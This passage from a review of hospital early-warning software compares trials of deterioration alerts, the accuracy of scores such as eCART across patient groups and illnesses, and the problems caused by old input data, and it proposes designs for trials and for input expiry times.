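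An older Australian trial tested emergency teams without any software. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomised 23 hospitals, 12 of which introduced a team that staff could call when a patient met set criteria. Calls nearly tripled, from 3.1 to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 in hospitals with the new team and 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

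That last figure suggests that an automatic notification might succeed where a team alone did not, because a team cannot help a patient if nobody calls it.

### The studies side by side

Ratios below 1 mean fewer deaths with the programme.

| Programme | Design | Who received the alert | Outcome | Effect | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas, New Jersey | Before and after, with a lower-scoring comparison group | Rapid response team | Death in hospital after a score of 60 | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.74–0.91) | Changes in who reaches 60 |
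| Advance Alert Monitor, California | Staged rollout at 19 hospitals | Remote nurses, then rapid response team | Death within 30 days of an alert | Relative risk 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | No randomisation; care improving over time |
| CHARTwatch, Toronto | Before and after, with wards that had no alerts | Ward doctors and charge nurse | Death outside palliative care | Relative risk 0.79 (0.53–1.18) against other wards | Few deaths; launch during the pandemic |
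| CONCERN, two US systems | 74 randomised units | Care team, through the record | Death in hospital | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53–0.78) | Chance differences between units |
| Stanford | Patients just above and below the threshold | Nurses and doctors | Team call, intensive care or cardiac arrest | 10.4 percentage points lower | Applies only near the threshold |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Sent and unsent alerts, not randomised | Nurses and doctors, or rapid response team | Escalated care; death | 43% more likely to escalate; fewer deaths | Differences between the groups |
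| St Louis, 2014 | Randomised sent and unsent alerts | Rapid response nurse | Death in hospital | Odds ratio 0.95 (0.51–1.76) | Only 43 deaths |
| Australia, 2005 | 23 randomised hospitals, no software | Emergency team, when staff called | Arrest, unexpected death or intensive care | 5.3 against 5.9 per 1,000 | Staff often did not call |

### What the score contributes and what the staff contribute

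It is reasonable to believe that some alert programmes save lives. The Kaiser and New Jersey studies produced similar estimates despite their different designs, and CONCERN adds randomised evidence. However, none of these studies can show that the benefit came from machine learning being more accurate, because none compared its model with NEWS alerts sent to the same people in the same way.

The New Jersey result suggests that accuracy was not the main obstacle to reducing deaths, because the Epic index used there had ranked patients less well than NEWS in the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues. If the New Jersey programme did reduce deaths, a hospital might have achieved much the same by sending automatic notifications based on NEWS.

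An automated score is still useful because it can be used to check every record at all hours and call for help automatically, which staff cannot easily do. The Australian trial shows how much a programme can lose when staff have to make the call themselves. At Kaiser and in New Jersey, the benefit most likely came from the automatic call together with the skilled person who answered it. CONCERN had no special team, so its benefit is the best candidate for an effect of the score itself, although that score largely reflected nurses' own concern.

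A trial could separate the effect of a more accurate score from the effect of a trained response team by randomising wards to four arrangements. Half the wards would use a machine-learning score and half would use NEWS, with thresholds set so that both flag the same number of patients a day. Within each half, some wards would send alerts automatically to a trained team, and the others would show the score to ward staff, who would decide whether to escalate. The trial should count deaths within 30 days among all admissions, so that neither hospice transfers nor changes in who gets flagged could distort the result.

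*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software warned doctors about high-risk heart tracings. The alerts reduced deaths from any cause, the trial's primary outcome.

The ward trial would have to be much larger. If 2% of patients normally die and the team reduces that to 1.8%, researchers would need about 146,000 admissions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If switching from NEWS to machine learning reduced deaths only from 2% to 1.9%, they would need about 600,000. Both figures would rise because the trial randomises wards rather than individual patients. Several hospital groups would have to run a trial of this size together.

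## Whether the scores work equally well for all patient groups

An alert programme can help only the patients the score flags, and eCART flags some groups less often than others before they deteriorate. Among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 46.6% of the scores that preceded a deterioration triggered an alert at the lower threshold, compared with 56.5% among Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. The gaps are wider between patients with different illnesses.

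### eCART's results by race and illness

The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces breaks down the results of eCART's test on stored records. These results use a threshold of 93 and count individual scores rather than patients.

| Group | Admissions | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,769,461 | 0.835 | 51.8% | 93.1% | 9.0% |
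| American Indian or Alaska Native | 6,468 | 0.814 | 46.6% | 93.8% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 26,681 | 0.847 | 52.9% | 93.4% | 9.0% |
| Black | 252,982 | 0.831 | 48.1% | 94.0% | 8.7% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 2,496 | 0.862 | 56.5% | 93.5% | 10.6% |
| White | 1,384,075 | 0.834 | 52.3% | 92.9% | 9.1% |
| Heart failure | 306,140 | 0.810 | 53.9% | 89.8% | 10.6% |
| COVID-19 | 49,834 | 0.858 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 9.6% |
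| Chronic lung disease | 443,263 | 0.824 | 53.9% | 91.1% | 9.3% |
| Sepsis | 639,802 | 0.836 | 56.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% |

AgileMD writes in the eCART summary that all five racial groups "met the performance thresholds for AUROC and sensitivity", but does not give those thresholds there, so readers cannot tell whether 46.6% met its threshold comfortably or barely. Bayesian Health published the target for its sepsis device, so readers can see that the device missed it. The eCART summary also omits the 96,759 admissions of patients whose race was other or unknown, and has no results by age, sex or Hispanic ethnicity.

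eCART's sensitivity is above average for all four illnesses in the table, so it must be below average for patients with none of them. Subtracting the sepsis counts from the totals shows that, among patients without sepsis, eCART gave an alert for only 38% of the scores that preceded a deterioration, and 6.3% of its alerts were correct. The 18-point gap in sensitivity between patients with and without sepsis is nearly twice the widest gap between racial groups.

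### Why similar AUROCs can hide different miss rates

A group's AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients within that group. If every score in the group fell by ten points, the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer patients would reach a score of 93.

The shift is the opposite for patients with COVID-19, who tend to score high whether or not they go on to deteriorate. The same threshold therefore flags more patients who deteriorate and more who don't. eCART ranked these patients by risk more accurately than average, but it wrongly flagged 15.4% of their scores that were not followed by deterioration, more than twice the overall rate of 6.9%. For heart failure, eCART had its lowest AUROC in the table but slightly better sensitivity than average.

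The same effect explains most of the difference between Black and White patients. Their AUROCs are almost equal, but Black patients' scores reach 93 less often, so they have fewer false alarms and more misses. Interpolating between the published results at 93 and 97 gives eCART a sensitivity of about 49% for White patients at the false-alarm rate of Black patients (6.0%), compared with 48.1% for Black patients. About three points of the four-point gap in sensitivity therefore come from where the threshold falls in each group's range of scores. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the same calculation removes only about half of the gap. The rest reflects poorer ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

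### How much of the gap could be chance

The summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 47.9% for sensitivity in American Indian and Alaska Native patients. AgileMD used the Clopper-Pearson method, which treats the 6,026 scores before a deterioration as independent. But a patient who scores 60 at noon will probably score about 60 at one o'clock. The whole test had 20 to 30 such scores for each deteriorating admission, so these 6,026 probably came from 200 to 300 admissions.

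The design effect used for ward trials gives a rough correction. With 25 scores per admission and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between them, it is 13, and the interval widens to about 42% to 51%. For Pacific Islander patients, the published interval of 54.5% to 58.5% widens to roughly 49% to 64%. The difference between Black and White patients remains after any reasonable correction, because it is based on thousands of deteriorations. Even if all 25 scores from an admission were identical, the interval for Black patients would be only about 47% to 49%.

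If Churpek and colleagues repeated their resampling check within each racial group, they would get more honest intervals for the small groups.

### What other studies have found

Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, ran the Epic Deterioration Index silently at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. The index was slightly better at ranking risk among patients under 60 than among older patients. But at the threshold chosen to best balance sensitivity against positive predictive value, its sensitivity in the younger group was 0.56 times that in the older group, and its alerts for younger patients were 1.56 times as likely to be correct. Both differences suggest that a younger patient had to be much sicker to reach the threshold.

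Older patients seem to have the opposite problem, which is more false alarms. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarises a 2025 study of CHARTwatch in Toronto by Colacci and colleagues, who found similar sensitivity across groups but more false alarms among the oldest patients. Specificity did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or type of neighbourhood. Models can also become less accurate at ranking patients by risk as age increases. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths after intensive care admission, the AUROC fell from 0.95 in patients aged 18 to 49 to 0.85 in those aged 80 or over. eCART's AUROC fell much less, from 0.861 at ages 18 to 33 to 0.822 at ages 65 to 78.

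Results by race differ between models. The Epic index was 1.21 times as sensitive in Black patients as in White patients, the reverse of eCART's pattern. In American Indian and Alaska Native patients the ratio was 0.64, in the same direction as eCART's pattern, but only 33 of their hospital stays involved a deterioration.

Cancer and surgery can affect a score's performance more than any of these characteristics. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that predicts death within 14 days at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Its AUROC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory disease, 0.77 for those with cancer and 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative care patients. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.869 for medical patients and 0.677 for surgical ones. eCART had an AUROC of 0.816 in surgical patients, so a drop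 that large is avoidable.

eCART's highest AUROC in any group was 0.909, for obstetric patients. This deserves some caution, because most new mothers are young and healthy, and a model can easily rank the few very sick ones above them. Many who deteriorate might still score below 93. The test also excluded women who stayed in labour and delivery throughout, so the result applies to those who spent time on an ordinary ward.

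The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies reports accuracy by patients' language. The Toronto hospital had no reliable language data. A nurse who does not speak a patient's language may find it harder to detect new confusion, which NEWS2 scores directly and eCART also takes into account.

### Where the differences come from

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and melanin in the skin affects the reading. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five devices that the English health service supplied for home use. All five gave higher readings for patients with darker skin at the same true oxygen level. At high oxygen levels the devices tended to read too low, so darker skin made them more accurate. Below a certain level, which varied by device, they read too high, and darker skin increased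 the error.

The average error was small, but it led to many more missed cases. In an invented example, a patient's true saturation is 90%, staff act on readings of 93% or less, and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Staff would miss this patient 7% of the time if the oximeter had no average error, and 16% of the time if it read 1 point too high on average. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites a study of patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%. True saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients.

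The error then enters the score. In the worked NEWS2 example, the patient's saturation of 94% contributed one of the seven points. A reading of 96% would have lowered the total to 6, below the threshold for an emergency team. The error could affect eCART both through the reading itself and through the amount of oxygen a patient receives, which is one of its most important inputs, because staff who see a reassuring reading are less likely to give oxygen. It is unknown how much this explains eCART's lower sensitivity in Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on its clinical effects is insufficient.

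A model can learn only from tests that staff order, and staff may not test all patient groups equally. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) treats lactate testing in intensive-care patients with sepsis as a template for this problem. If doctors are slower to worry about one group and so order fewer tests, the missing results will make that group's sick patients look safer than they are.

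A shortage of training examples, the usual explanation for such gaps, fits eCART poorly. Black patients made up 32% of its training admissions but only 14% of its test admissions. Pacific Islander patients had the highest AUROC of any racial group despite having the fewest training admissions (666).

Removing race from the inputs would not guarantee equal treatment either. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that machine-learning models can work out a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

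Transfer can be a biased label because doctors may transfer patients in one group more readily than equally ill patients in another. Suppose groups A and B each contain 50 severely ill and 50 moderately ill patients, and the model flags 40 of the severe cases and 15 of the moderate ones in each. Doctors transfer all the severely ill patients. They also transfer 40 of the moderately ill patients in group A but only 10 in group B, without regard to the score.

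Group A then has 90 transfers and group B has 60. The model flagged 52 of the transfers in group A, a sensitivity of 58%, and 43 in group B, or 72%. It appears to work better for group B, although it scored both groups the same way and the hospital undertreated group B.

Byrd and colleagues suggest that White patients may go to intensive care sooner and more often than equally ill American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and that this could explain the Epic index's poorer results. But in the example, fewer transfers of moderately ill patients would raise the index's apparent sensitivity in the undertreated group, so this bias is more likely to hide a shortfall in sensitivity than to create one.

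Some patients near the end of life choose not to go to intensive care. An alert for such a patient counts as false if the patient recovers on the ward and as correct if the patient dies, even though nobody was trying to prevent the death. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* names these decisions as a possible source of unfairness because they make the outcome labels inconsistent. Such decisions are more common among older patients and people with advanced cancer, two groups for which models often do worse.

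An alert can itself lead to such a decision. After CHARTwatch began, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, but it did not change significantly among other patients. Doctors may have started asking homeless patients what they wanted. A hospital should still check how many of the orders limited treatment, because such limits could reduce transfers without improving patients' health.

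### Excluded groups, small groups and groups with known gaps

Hospitals need to distinguish between patient groups in which nobody has tested a model, groups in which the test included too few patients, and groups in which the model clearly performs worse.

Bayesian Health has not validated its sepsis device in children, patients in labour or maternity units, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. The FDA summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives this list in a table comparing the device with an older one. The statement of intended use excludes children but covers adults throughout their hospital stay, so a hospital that read only that statement might switch the device on in a maternity unit. Applying the 90-minute limit also requires the software to have a record of when the operation ended.

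eCART's limits are simpler. It is for adults on wards, and AgileMD says it has no clearance for children, intensive care or outpatient settings. Epic left labour and delivery patients out of the training data for its index, so Byrd and colleagues left them out of their test.

When a patient group is small, a real difference in how well a score works can miss statistical significance and be mistaken for equal performance. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model for children in intensive care that detected 83% of critical events in White patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference had a *P* value of 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness". But the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data cannot rule out a very large gap. The observed gap of 26 percentage points is a reason to collect more data.

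The Bayesian Health summary also reports no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity. But if 35 of the test's 233 septic visits came from one group, the device's sensitivity would have to be about 15 percentage points lower in that group than in everyone else for the difference to be statistically significant. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* found that the Epic index's predictions did not differ by race or sex in patients with COVID-19, but only 103 of its patients deteriorated.

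Researchers would need about 780 deteriorations in the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 50% to 45%, even with a very large comparison group. At Yale's rate of 4.6%, that means about 17,000 admissions. The 21 hospitals in the eCART test recorded 6,468 admissions of American Indian and Alaska Native patients over 14 years, so hospitals would have to pool their data to study such groups properly. Combined groups, such as young Black women, are even smaller, and Byrd and colleagues had too few patients when they tried to analyse them.

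A hospital may be right to keep using a model that is known to work less well for some patient groups. eCART's AUROC was lower in American Indian and Alaska Native patients than in any other racial group, but it was 0.814, compared with 0.746 for NEWS. Withholding eCART from these patients would leave them with a less accurate score.

### Equal sensitivity or equally reliable alerts

A hospital that wants a fair score must decide whether the software should find the same share of deteriorations in every group or give alerts that are equally likely to be correct in every group. When one group deteriorates more often than another, a model that ranks patients equally well in both groups cannot achieve both goals, because positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) falls when deterioration is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The next table uses invented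 figures for 10,000 scores in each group.

| | Group A | Group B, equal sensitivity | Group B, equal positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before a deterioration | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| False alerts | 672 | 693 | 67 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 7% | 23% |

If the software detects the same share of deteriorations in both groups, staff soon learn that most alerts for group B are false. The hospital can make those alerts as reliable as group A's by raising the threshold for group B, but the software then misses 80 of 100 deteriorations in that group instead of 50.

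eCART's single threshold comes closer to equal reliability. Apart from the small Pacific Islander group, positive predictive value varies only from 8.7% to 9.1% between racial groups, while sensitivity varies from 46.6% to 52.9%. Someone who judged fairness by the reliability of alerts would pass the model, and someone who judged it by missed patients might not. Since the purpose of the software is to find patients whom staff have overlooked, sensitivity seems the better first test, with false alarms as a limit on how far to pursue it.

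### What a hospital can do about a gap

Separate thresholds work well when the groups differ mainly in how high their scores are. Raising eCART's threshold from 93 to 97 for patients with COVID-19 would reduce the false-alarm rate from 15.4% to 9.3%. Sensitivity would fall to 55.9%, still higher than the 51.8% for the average patient at a threshold of 93.

Lowering the threshold for Black patients until sensitivity matched that for White patients would be less efficient. By a rough extrapolation from the published figures, it would add about 30 false alerts for each additional correct one. The software would also have to treat patients differently by race, which raises questions under anti-discrimination law, and some patients decline to state their race. Thresholds based on age or illness avoid some of these difficulties.

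**Recalibration** can also correct predicted risks group by group. The study of deaths after intensive care admission found calibration errors of more than two percentage points in two racial groups and marked both for recalibration before use. It suits outcomes that hospitals record reliably, such as death, but can worsen the harm if the label is biased. In the transfer example, group B had a third fewer transfers than group A because doctors undertreated it. Recalibrating to those transfers would lower group B's predicted risks and produce fewer alerts for patients who already received too little care.

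Excluding a patient group from scoring makes sense when there is no relevant evidence on how the model performs for that group, as with the Bayesian Health device in a maternity unit. Staff then need to know that the software is not monitoring these patients. Software that withholds scores case by case can also leave some groups less monitored than others if it withholds their scores more often.

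Extra monitoring helps even when nobody knows why a score works less well for one patient group. If a patient with dark skin looks breathless but has a normal oximeter reading, staff can measure oxygen directly in a sample of arterial blood. Better devices might eventually reduce the need for this check. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, argue from a mathematical model that oximeters with single-wavelength light sources could minimise the error caused by melanin. Correcting the reading would improve NEWS2, eCART and the nurse's own judgement, whereas a new threshold would change only the alerts.

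## How old the input data may be

Even an accurate reading becomes less useful as it ages. Input age is the time between a measurement and the score that uses it. A screen that shows only when the software calculated the score can hide the input age. Suppose the software calculated a score at 2 a.m., but the nurse last took the patient's vital signs at 10 p.m., and the latest blood results come from a sample drawn at 6 a.m. the previous day. The score uses vital signs that are 4 hours old and blood results that are 20 hours old, so it can't reflect any change in the patient after 10 p.m.

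Input data are often this old. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three to four hours later. Long gaps between vital-sign measurements also occur in very sick patients. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* covers 144 patients with COVID-19, of whom 26% died in hospital. While these patients had no continuous monitor, the longest quarter of the gaps between nurses' observations lasted about 4.6 to 15 hours.

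### Four times for one reading

Every reading has four times: when it is measured, when it is entered in the record, when the software uses it to calculate a score, and when someone sees that score. A nurse might take a blood pressure at 10 p.m. and enter it at 10.40. The software calculates a score a minute later, and a doctor sees the score at 2 a.m.

Blood tests also require laboratory processing. Yang and colleagues distinguish between when a sample is collected, when the result is produced, and when clinicians can see it, and note that these times may be hours apart. A blood value can also lag behind the patient's condition, and timestamps don't record this delay. For example, creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, can rise hours or days after the kidneys begin to fail.

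Software may have only some of these times. At a hospital described in *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management*, nurses enter vital signs on handheld devices, which add a timestamp once the set is complete. If a nurse writes the readings on paper and types them in an hour later, they will appear an hour more recent than they are.

Backdating causes a different problem for researchers. Suppose a nurse enters a reading at 11.30 p.m. and correctly marks it as taken at 10 p.m. Anyone who later tests a model on the stored record will find a 10 p.m. reading, and may credit the model with 90 minutes of warning that it could not have given. This may be one reason why eCARTv5 ranked patients slightly less accurately live than on stored records. When Churpek and colleagues scored the same 162,335 admissions both ways, the live software also produced 12% more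 scores, and the average score was 53 instead of 49.

### When the software calculates

Deterioration models follow different schedules. The table includes the systems already introduced and two others. MCURES is a University of Michigan model described in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. The Visensia Safety Index is a commercial score that *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* tested with continuous monitors.

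| System | When it calculates | What may be old when staff look |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | When staff document any vital sign | All the other inputs, and the score itself until the next vital sign |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Every 15 minutes | Any input, because the timer does not wait for new readings |
| Bayesian Health sepsis device | Within an hour of new data reaching the record | Data that reached the record late, plus up to an hour |
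| MCURES | Every four hours from 1 a.m. to 9 p.m. | Any input, plus up to four hours since the calculation |
| Visensia Safety Index | Every minute, from monitor data | Very little while the monitor is working |

A score that is recalculated often may still be based on old data. For the patient in the opening example, the Epic index would produce 16 scores between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., all from the same set of vital signs. Epic has not made the index's structure or parameters public, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, so a hospital cannot look up how old a reading can be and still be used in the score.

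eCART's schedule ensures that each score includes at least one newly documented vital sign, but possibly only one. A nurse who records just a temperature triggers a score that may use a six-hour-old blood pressure. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces mentions no other trigger. If there is none, an abnormal potassium result that arrives at 3 a.m. will not affect the score until someone documents a vital sign, perhaps at 6 a.m.

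eCART's rule that staff must confirm monitor readings keeps out false ones, such as a very low oxygen saturation from a loose finger probe, but it also means that a real fall in saturation has no effect on the score until someone confirms it. Visensia relies on a filter instead of a nurse. It smooths out extreme readings when those around them are reassuring, which removes many errors but might also delay its response to a sudden collapse.

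A ward could use unconfirmed and confirmed readings for different purposes. An unconfirmed reading could prompt a nurse to check the patient, while the model would update the score only after staff confirmed the value. A loose probe would then lead to a short visit from the nurse but would not distort the score.

### Filling the gaps

Software that lacks a current value usually carries the last one forward and treats it as current, as eCARTv5 does. This is reasonable for a measurement that changes slowly but risky for one that can change within minutes, such as blood pressure. Other inputs cover a past period by design. One of eCARTv5's inputs is the highest respiratory rate of the previous 24 hours, so a rate of 30 at 8 a.m. still counts at 2 a.m. the next day. The model was trained on past patients to account for what a high rate at some point in that period implies, so it does not treat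 the old rate as current.

A gentler method reduces the influence of a result as it ages. Redfern, Pimentel and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit*, combined NEWS with a points score for seven routine blood tests. They put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted them by *T*, the hours since the latest blood result:

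risk index = *w* × blood score + (1 − *w*) × NEWS, where *w* = 0.26 × (1 − *T* / 120)

New blood results therefore supply 26% of the index. Their share falls steadily to zero after 120 hours, when the index is simply NEWS.

A hypothetical patient scores 4 of 20 possible points on NEWS (0.20) and 9 of 15 on the blood score (0.60). With new blood results, the index is 0.30, above the threshold of 0.27 that Redfern and colleagues matched to a NEWS of 5. If nobody repeats the tests and the vital signs stay the same, the index falls to 0.29 after 20 hours and just below the threshold after 40. The patient then drops off the alert list, although nobody has found any improvement. Giving old blood results less weight works better when they were normal. With a NEWS of 6 and normal blood results, the index starts at 0.22 and passes the threshold after just over three days, when the old results no longer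 offer much reassurance.

The combined index ranked patients better than NEWS alone, with an AUROC of 0.901 against 0.877 in Portsmouth and 0.916 against 0.898 in Oxford. This shows that adding blood tests helps, but not that reducing their weight as they age does. The method also measures age from the most recent result of any of the seven tests, so a new haemoglobin result restores a four-day-old creatinine to full weight. Redfern and colleagues acknowledge that tests stay relevant for different lengths of time, and suggest a separate rule for each.

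Other methods fill a gap with a typical or normal value. In the Redfern index, a test not yet done during the admission scores zero, the same as a normal result. Assuming a normal value is a poor choice if patients with gaps are sicker than average, and there is some evidence that they are. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients. Incomplete sets were twice as likely as complete ones to contain a reading that should have led to an alert (15.1% against 7.6%), even though they had fewer readings. Perhaps nurses stopped partway through to deal with the abnormal reading.

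### Timing as a signal

The remaining option is to let the model learn from whether a measurement is missing. A decision tree can split on whether lactate has been measured as easily as on whether it is high. This can improve predictions because staff choose whom to test and when.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest demonstration, with 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each common laboratory test, it compared how well the result and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the pattern of earlier tests) predicted whether the patient was alive three years later. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests (68%).

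In one study, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 a.m. test survived three years. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts from a 4 p.m. test, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high counts. Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 a.m. unless a patient is already ill, so the time of a test can indicate illness without causing harm. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the difference.

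Three-year survival is a very different outcome from deterioration within a day, and many of these patients were never on a ward. But Agniel and colleagues cite a more relevant example, in which acute-care patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. CONCERN, the nursing-record score that did well in a randomised trial, uses the same kind of pattern.

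A fixed age limit can hide the fact that a doctor ordered a test. If the software deletes every lactate result after 24 hours and leaves a blank, it can no longer distinguish a patient whose doctor ordered the test 30 hours ago from one whose doctors never saw a reason to order it. A better rule would delete the old value but keep the time since the last test as a separate input.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on timing. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, which Yang and colleagues cite, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) analysed about 43 million hospitalisations. Their model predicted hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. They warn that the model can still rate a patient as high-risk because a doctor ordered a test, even after the doctor has seen a normal result and ruled out the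 suspected illness.

A long gap between observations is hard to interpret. A patient may have had no observations since 10 p.m. because the nurse considers him stable, or because the nurse has spent the night with an emergency in the next bay. A model trained mostly on stable patients may lower its risk estimate in both cases. The timing of observations is therefore a useful input only if something else prevents a long gap from lowering the estimate.

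### Finding a limit for each input

The published limits do not follow a common standard. eCARTv5 discards blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours because, according to Churpek and colleagues, these values change quickly and doctors tend to order the tests for deteriorating patients. The Redfern index stops using blood test results after 120 hours because that was the average length of stay among the patients used to develop the blood score. Neither paper describes testing how different limits affect accuracy.

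The method below is a design proposal, not an established procedure.

Comparing scores that happened to use old readings with scores that used new ones would mislead developers, because staff test sick patients more often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues found in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014) that patients whom anaesthetists classed as having life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. Old readings belong disproportionately to stable patients, so a model could seem to do well with old readings only because those patients are easy to classify.

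Artificial ageing avoids this by scoring the same patients twice. The developer takes validation records that preserve when each value became visible, hides every respiratory rate from the last four hours, and recalculates the scores with the older rates. The alert threshold and all other inputs stay the same, so any loss of sensitivity comes from the missing recent readings. The developer then tries longer periods until sensitivity drops below a floor set in advance. In symbols, where *S*(*h*) is the sensitivity when one input is at least *h* hours old:

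maximum age = the largest *h* for which *S*(*h*) ≥ the floor

These invented results show how the limits would differ between inputs:

| Minimum age of the input | Sensitivity, respiratory rate aged | Sensitivity, systolic pressure aged | Sensitivity, creatinine aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ageing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 37% | 40% | 49% |
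| 48 hours | 34% | 37% | 47% |
| 72 hours | 33% | 36% | 45% |

With a floor of 47%, the maximum age would be 4 hours for respiratory rate, 8 for systolic pressure and 48 for creatinine.

Using the same patients twice also makes small losses easier to detect. With 1,000 deteriorating patients, a sensitivity of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either side, which is as large as the loss that matters here. But if ageing an input removes 50 correct alerts and adds 20, comparing each patient's two results gives an estimated loss of three points, with an interval from about 1.4 to 4.6.

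The developer should set a ceiling on false alerts as well as considering sensitivity, because an old, abnormal reading can keep a recovered patient's score high. Age limits that are safe one at a time may not be safe together, so a final test should set every input to its maximum age. Averages can also mislead, because an old creatinine result matters little for most patients but a great deal for one whose kidneys are failing.

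According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, Bayesian Health ran similar tests on its sepsis device, altering input values and simulating different rates of missing data to measure the effect on performance. The summary gives no results from those tests and does not mention testing the device with out-of-date inputs.

### Turning limits into an expiry time

Once each input has a maximum age, the software can calculate when a score stops being current. This too is a proposal:

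expiry time = the earliest value of (time of measurement + maximum age) among the required inputs

For the patient in the opening example, the invented limits would keep the systolic pressure valid until 6 a.m. and the creatinine for another 28 hours. The respiratory rate, taken at 10 p.m., would reach its limit at 2 a.m. The software would then display a request for a new respiratory rate instead of issuing another score that looks new.

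| Part of the design | What it would do | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age for each input | Discard the old value but keep its age | eCARTv5's limit for blood gas and lactate |
| Required and optional inputs | Give a current score only if the essential readings are recent enough | Visensia needs at least three of four vital signs |
| Expiry time on the score | Mark the score as out of date | Due times for observations on handheld devices |
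| Oldest required input on screen | Show "respiratory rate: 4 hours old" beside the score | None; this part is only a proposal |
| Prompt to remeasure | Name the reading that staff need to repeat | Overdue warnings on handheld devices |

The handheld devices already come close to this. They schedule the next observation 30 minutes to 12 hours ahead, depending on the patient's early warning score. A white clock appears when less than a quarter of the interval remains, turns amber when the observation is due, and turns red when it is overdue by 30% of the interval. For a four-hour interval, the clock appears after three hours, turns amber after four, and turns red after five hours and 12 minutes.

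A clock does not ensure that staff take readings on time. At the hospital that used these devices, the timing of observations still varied with the time of day. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* cites a study in which electronic charting made observations more punctual. But at a Danish hospital described in *Imperfect Implementation of an Early Warning Scoring System*, staff did not always observe patients more often when their scores required it. The paper attributes this partly to staff not understanding why an abnormal score matters.

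An expired high score should stay on screen, marked as out of date, until someone reassesses the patient, because an alert that disappeared after four hours could leave a sick patient unattended. An expired low score should no longer appear as low risk.

Strict limits could require much more nursing time. Under NEWS2, a patient who scores 0 may go 12 hours between observations, so the software would have a current score for only a third of the day if respiratory rate expired after four hours. Moving 20 such patients to four-hourly observations would add 80 sets a day. At five minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of nursing time, and nurses would have to wake patients who need sleep. For low-risk patients, it would usually be better to let the score expire and keep the normal schedule.

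### When the data feed fails

Inputs can also become out of date when the connection to the software breaks, even if staff are measuring patients on time. In its live test, eCART ran on cloud servers and received data as electronic messages from hospital systems. If the vital-sign messages stopped, eCART would produce no new scores, and the last one might stay on screen. If only the laboratory messages stopped, it would keep producing scores from old blood results, and nothing would look wrong. A system that calculates scores at fixed intervals could keep issuing them after both types of message had stopped.

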